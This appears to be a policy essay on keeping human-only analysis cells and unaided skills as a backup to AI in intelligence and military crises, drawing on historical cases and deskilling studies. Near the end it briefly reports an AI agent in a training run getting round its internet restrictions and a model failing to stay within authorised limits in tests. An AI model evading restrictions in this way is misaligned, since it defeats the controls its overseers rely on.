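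On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, and the satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. No group of analysts could have met in time, but an assessment of how the United States would start a war could help an officer in his position if he already knew it, though a wrong one would have done harm just as quickly. Some decisions leave no time even to apply an assessment already known, as when a ship's crew has seconds to shoot at an incoming missile.

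In August 1964, two American destroyers reported a night attack by North Vietnamese boats. Early that afternoon, Washington time, their commander cabled that many of the reports looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for confirmation and got it from the admiral in charge of the Pacific, who relied partly on intercepted messages. There were hours to check the reports before President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes shortly before midnight. An NSA historian later concluded that no attack had taken place that night, and some of the intercepts probably described a clash two days earlier. A linguist with the original Vietnamese might have noticed this in a few hours. This is probably the best case for a small human-only cell, because the question was narrow and could be answered from a handful of messages.

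Given weeks, several groups can report and compare their reasons, but more time doesn't settle who is right. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British agencies warned that it would. French intelligence independently concluded that the cost would deter Moscow, and its assessment reached the French government in time but was wrong.

### Staffing a cell day and night

A crisis that lasts only hours is the hardest to staff for, because the cell's members have to be at their desks when it starts. Filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, and leave and training raise that number. Someone paid for 2,080 hours a year who misses 11 days for public holidays, 25 for leave and illness and 15 for training is on shift for about 1,670 hours. Covering all 8,760 hours in a year therefore takes 5.2 people per seat, or about 21 for a four-seat cell.

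A cell of about 20 people would cost about $5 million a year at an assumed $250,000 a person, which is little for an intelligence agency. Finding the people is harder. A top-secret clearance usually takes months, and the most sensitive sources require separate approval, so an agency can't recruit the cell after a crisis begins.

Regional expertise requires still more people. If the four seats go to specialists on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, each specialist has no equally expert colleague to argue with. Keeping two specialists per country on duty at all times would take eight seats and about 42 people. Few agencies could spare that many without weakening the desks that produce the main assessment.

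Other work will also pull analysts out of the cell just when it needs them. Suppose an agency has 30 analysts who know Iran well and ten are in the cell. Within hours of a crisis, the main staff will want those ten back, with good reason, because it will have more questions to answer. The agency could rule that only its director may move them, but the director would then have to resist requests from senior staff when the agency is busiest.

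Covering only 12 hours a day would halve the staff to about 11 people. In an emergency, eight people can fill four seats day and night by working 12-hour shifts with no days off, or 84 hours a week. They could probably keep that up for a week or two before fatigue made their judgements worse than those of the machines they were supposed to check. The weakness of part-time cover is that a crisis may begin when the cell is off duty, as it would have been when Hamas attacked early on a Saturday that was also a religious holiday.

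### Designs that reduce the delay

Much of the delay depends on when the human-only cell receives the question. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides staff work into five stages: a requirement arrives, someone assigns it, analysts break the problem down, they produce a paper or briefing, and the agency carries out the decision. In a sequential design, the cell starts after the staff have produced the paper, while in a parallel design it receives the requirement when the staff do.

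If the staff take six hours, including coordination, and the cell takes five, the leader waits 11 hours when the cell starts after the staff finish. If they work in parallel, both finish by hour six, and comparing their work takes perhaps another half hour. Sequential review also makes the cell somewhat less independent, but it lets the cell concentrate on the few claims in the finished paper that matter most, which suits catching the kind of error General Claude described.

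Running the cell in parallel with the staff helps less as the staff get faster. If AI and quicker coordination cut the staff's time to one hour, the leader waits four more hours for the cell. Canter, who has worked as a staff officer at the White House, at the Pentagon and in the intelligence community, supports more automation but warns that interdependent teams fall out of sync if they work at very different speeds. Leaders would soon stop reading the cell's analysis if it kept arriving after they had moved on to the next question.

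A fixed deadline prevents this. The leader's office sets a time, and the cell files whatever it has, along with a list of what it read. After an hour, that might be a paragraph based on ten reports. The main staff should not set the deadline, because they could use it to shut the cell out. The cell should be free to write that it doesn't yet know.

Standing assessments take the least time in a crisis because analysts write most of them beforehand. If the cell covered 20 possible crises and spent three working days revising each assessment every three months, the work would take 240 days a year, a little more than one person's working time. When a crisis starts, the cell needs only to report what has changed. However, old judgements can become hard to change. The Israeli belief that Hamas was deterred was in effect a standing assessment, and it lasted more than two years. Each assessment should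 therefore list the events that would prove it wrong, and the leader should read it before a crisis.

A leader can also split the decision, for example by recalling staff from leave and moving ships out of harbour at once, but waiting for the cell's analysis before ordering a strike. This works only if the early steps are easy to undo and don't alarm the other side. A general mobilisation is usually hard to undo and alarming.

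### Whether delay loses crises

The main objection to human-only analysis is that a government can lose a crisis while its analysts are still writing. Israel's leaders received a clear warning of war before dawn on 6 October 1973. The defence minister and chief of staff then argued about how many reservists to call up, and Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up only after nine in the morning, about five hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Reservists who could have been on their way to the front were still at home. The objection is stronger if the adversary's staff use AI, because the slower side may spend the whole crisis responding to moves that are already out of date.

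Waiting can also keep a crisis from becoming a war. President John F. Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. He waited six days, then announced a naval blockade. American intelligence estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were some 42,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. An early strike followed by an invasion could have started a nuclear war.

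Kennedy's deliberation gave Soviet crews more time to prepare the missiles. He could keep his discovery secret for most of the week, which would be harder now that commercial satellites photograph the same sites. Time pressure affects machines as well. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons when the game had a deadline.

The two cases differ in what more analysis could have changed. By the morning of 6 October the Israelis knew war was coming, and more analysis would not have helped them. Kennedy did not know how Moscow would respond to a strike or what was on the island. A leader deciding whether to wait for a human-only assessment could ask what it might tell him that would change his order, and what the other side will have done by the time it arrives. If a parallel cell has already filed a one-page assessment that agrees with the staff,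 he loses only the few minutes it takes to read it.

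## Celestial navigation and other unaided skills kept as a backup

A human-only cell is useful in a crisis only if its members can still do the work unaided. Skills fade with disuse, and some organisations already spend money to keep a manual method as a backup to a machine that does the job better. The US Navy, for example, stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later resumed.

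### The Navy's return to the sextant

A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the star's position at that moment, so the angle places the ship somewhere along a line on the chart. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. Done well, this locates the ship to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within metres and works in cloud.

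Sources differ on when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* gives 1998, while the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives 2006. According to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), the full course ended in the late 1990s and all training in the fleet ended in 2006, so the Academy probably dropped the course first and the remaining lessons later.

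The Navy resumed training for the navigators and assistant navigators of surface warships in 2011, and the Academy resumed classes in the summer of 2015. Ryan Rogers, an officer who taught there, told Military Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup." Press reports stressed cyberattacks, but Arneson thought ordinary faults, such as electrical failures and satellite malfunctions, were more likely to leave a ship without GPS.

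The Academy's students got three hours of celestial navigation as part of a longer navigation course. They learned the theory from slides, homework and tests but were not taught to use a sextant, a spokeswoman told the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. Officers at the Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, got 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. The Navy was also planning advanced training for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate.

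None of these accounts reports how many officers can find their position by the stars, or how accurately. Arneson wrote that nearly 600 midshipmen who sailed on summer cruises came away with a practical understanding of the benefits, but that doesn't show they could take a fix alone. Three hours of instruction probably taught most of them little more than that the method exists. That may be enough for most officers, since a ship needs only one or two people who can take a fix.

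The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, helped the Naval Academy rebuild its programme, according to The Maritime Executive. An intelligence agency that let unaided analysis lapse would need a similar place to relearn it. Universities and allied services might fill that role, but they are adopting language models too.

### Manual flying

Airline pilots face a problem closer to the analyst's, because the autopilot does most of the flying on an ordinary day. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload was low and to stress manual flying in training. Europe's regulator issued similar advice the same year. Both were guidance, so airlines could decide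 how much practice to allow.

In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues published an experiment on how well pilots retain manual flying skills. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

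The study was small, with sixteen pilots, and the link with mind-wandering is only a correlation. But if the pattern is general, it is bad news for analysts, because nearly all their work depends on the kind of skill that faded.

### Doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

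The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined on days without AI. The confidence interval for that six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

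Poland also suspended its screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to work through their waiting lists, so the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought this gap could matter a great deal.

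The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the rate without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined from using it. A change in patients or workload that lowered detection rates both with and without AI would produce the same pattern.

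Much of the fall also came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Doctors who start with an unusually good few months also tend to return towards the average anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

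| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after giving up the software. However, the margin of error for the experienced group allows a fall of about five points, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, and the loss may disappear once people stop.

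An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, which followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study team included developers of the AI system. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is therefore plausible and might be temporary.

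### Experiments with language models

Language models replace more of the user's thinking than polyp-detection software does, and most experiments on them study learning. In one randomised trial, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students scored 48% higher in practice than students without access, but 17% lower in a later unaided exam. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to guide students through problems largely avoided this harm.

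Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that using AI impaired people's unaided performance within 15 minutes. They had online participants solve fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. People who had used the model solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as many.

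Part of that gap came from the study's design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass by asking the model. In a second experiment they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. How people used the model seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had it. People chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this.

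Longer tests have produced conflicting results, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In a trial with 120 people, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained had used it mainly to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work without it. In a third trial, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an assistant did no worse on follow-up questions they answered without it.

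These experiments lasted from minutes to weeks, and most participants had little at stake. Pay in Liu's study, for example, did not depend on correct answers. The experiments suggest that people learn less from a task when they let a model do it, but not that an analyst with 15 years' experience will forget how to weigh a source.

### Why analysis is harder to keep in reserve

No published study appears to have tested whether intelligence analysts or military planners lose unaided skill after working with language models. The nearest thing is expert opinion. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that models favour step-by-step reasoning and could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

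Declines in analysts' unaided judgement would be hard to study because analysis has no equivalent of GPS to check against. A midshipman who takes a star fix can compare it with the satellite position in seconds and see that she is four miles out. Agencies often learn late or never whether an analyst was right, so a decline could go unnoticed for years.

Her AI-assisted work would not reveal the problem either. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards on their own. A manager who reads only assisted drafts will probably overestimate how well the staff can work without AI.

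Celestial navigation is also easier to keep as a backup than intelligence analysis. The stars hardly move, so an officer who relearns the method after ten years can use it the same evening. An Iran analyst who has relied on summaries for two years needs more than a refresher in method, because the people in Tehran have changed and she has not been reading what they say. Her agency has to maintain her knowledge of Iran as well as her technique.

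Junior analysts may never acquire the skill. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Pfaff, who teaches and does research at the US National Intelligence University, expects AI co-authorship to cut into their discussions with mentors. A poor first draft used to show the mentor what the junior had misunderstood, but a fluent one written with a model may hide it. When the Navy stopped teaching the sextant for a decade or so, it still had older officers who had used one. If an agency's recruits use models from their first day, it could run out of people who have worked without them when the current generation retires.

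### How likely is it that a model disappears?

The Navy trains for GPS outages even though GPS has seldom failed for long. Access to AI models has already been less dependable. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that when Trump gave the order on 27 February 2026, most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already built into military platforms.

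Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic*. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon cleared other companies' models for its most secret networks on 1 May. Without the six-month grace period, staff on those networks might have had no frontier model for nine weeks. The changeover took longer than six months.

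The order also affected people who had never bought Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. A staff could therefore lose a tool because a supplier had built it on Claude.

Companies can withdraw models too. In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a pause in further training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Most reports treated this as a pause in training, and there is no public sign that a government customer lost a model. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal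 tests. An agency that had planned its work around the new model would have had to keep using the old one.

Losing one company's model is a real risk, but an agency would usually get some notice and could find a replacement within weeks or months. Nobody has yet lost every model at once, but a network failure or cyberattack could cause that, probably for hours or days. To prepare for such an outage, an agency needs a few dozen people who can work unaided the same day, but it doesn't need to keep its entire workforce in practice.

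### What upkeep would take

Rotation through the AI-free cell is the most direct way to keep people in practice. If the Norwegian researchers are right that lost skill returns after people stop using AI, analysts should spend months at a time in the cell instead of one day a week. But a cell of 20 people who each stay six months trains only 40 a year. An agency with 400 analysts would need ten years to rotate them all, and by then the first analysts would be badly out of practice. The agency would do better to follow the Navy by training a small group thoroughly and giving everyone else an introduction.

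The small group also needs a rule about recent practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before they carry passengers. The cell could require each member to write one unaided assessment every 90 days. A senior analyst would mark it and question the member about it. Anyone who missed an assessment would come off the crisis roster until they had caught up.

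New analysts need a different approach because they have no skill to maintain yet. An agency could keep them off models for their first six months, or give them a model restricted to questions and hints, with no drafting. The mathematics trials give some support for the hint-only version, which would also let juniors keep a tool their colleagues have. It would not make their judgement more independent, since the hints would still come from the model.

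Exercises with the models switched off would show whether these backup skills work. They should be unannounced, and search and translation should be switched off too, since losing the whole network is much harder on a staff than losing only a chatbot. A half-day each month for 400 analysts takes 19,200 hours a year, roughly the working time of 11 or 12 people, or about $3 million at $250,000 a person.

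One obstacle in the Pentagon is Hegseth's rule that exercises without meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Planners could get around it by giving the same problem to two groups, one with AI models and one without. The exercise would still use AI, and planners could compare the two groups' results.

The agency could also measure skill, though slowly, by scoring forecasts that analysts recorded before opening a model. Suppose the analysts' unaided answers fell from 80% right to 74%, a drop as large as the one in Poland. The agency would need about 770 questions before the drop and 770 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. One analyst answering five a week would need three years for each set. Twenty analysts answering different questions could finish each set in about eight weeks, if the agency could write that many good questions. The agency might detect a decline in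 the cell as a whole this way, but hardly ever in one person.

Keeping up unaided skills burdens people who get little of the benefit. A desk chief who releases an analyst for six months loses her work now, while the gain goes to a leader in some future crisis. Unless required and funded to release her, the chief will probably keep her at her desk and keep using AI models. Airlines have the same problem, and regulators partly solve it by making some practice compulsory for every company. The Chief of Naval Operations ordered the return of celestial navigation, and the Navy wrote it into its manual of officers' core competencies so that a later instructor short of time could not drop it. The director of national intelligence could do something similar for intelligence agencies through a directive like the one on analytic standards, with money from a central budget so that the desk chief could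 hire a replacement.
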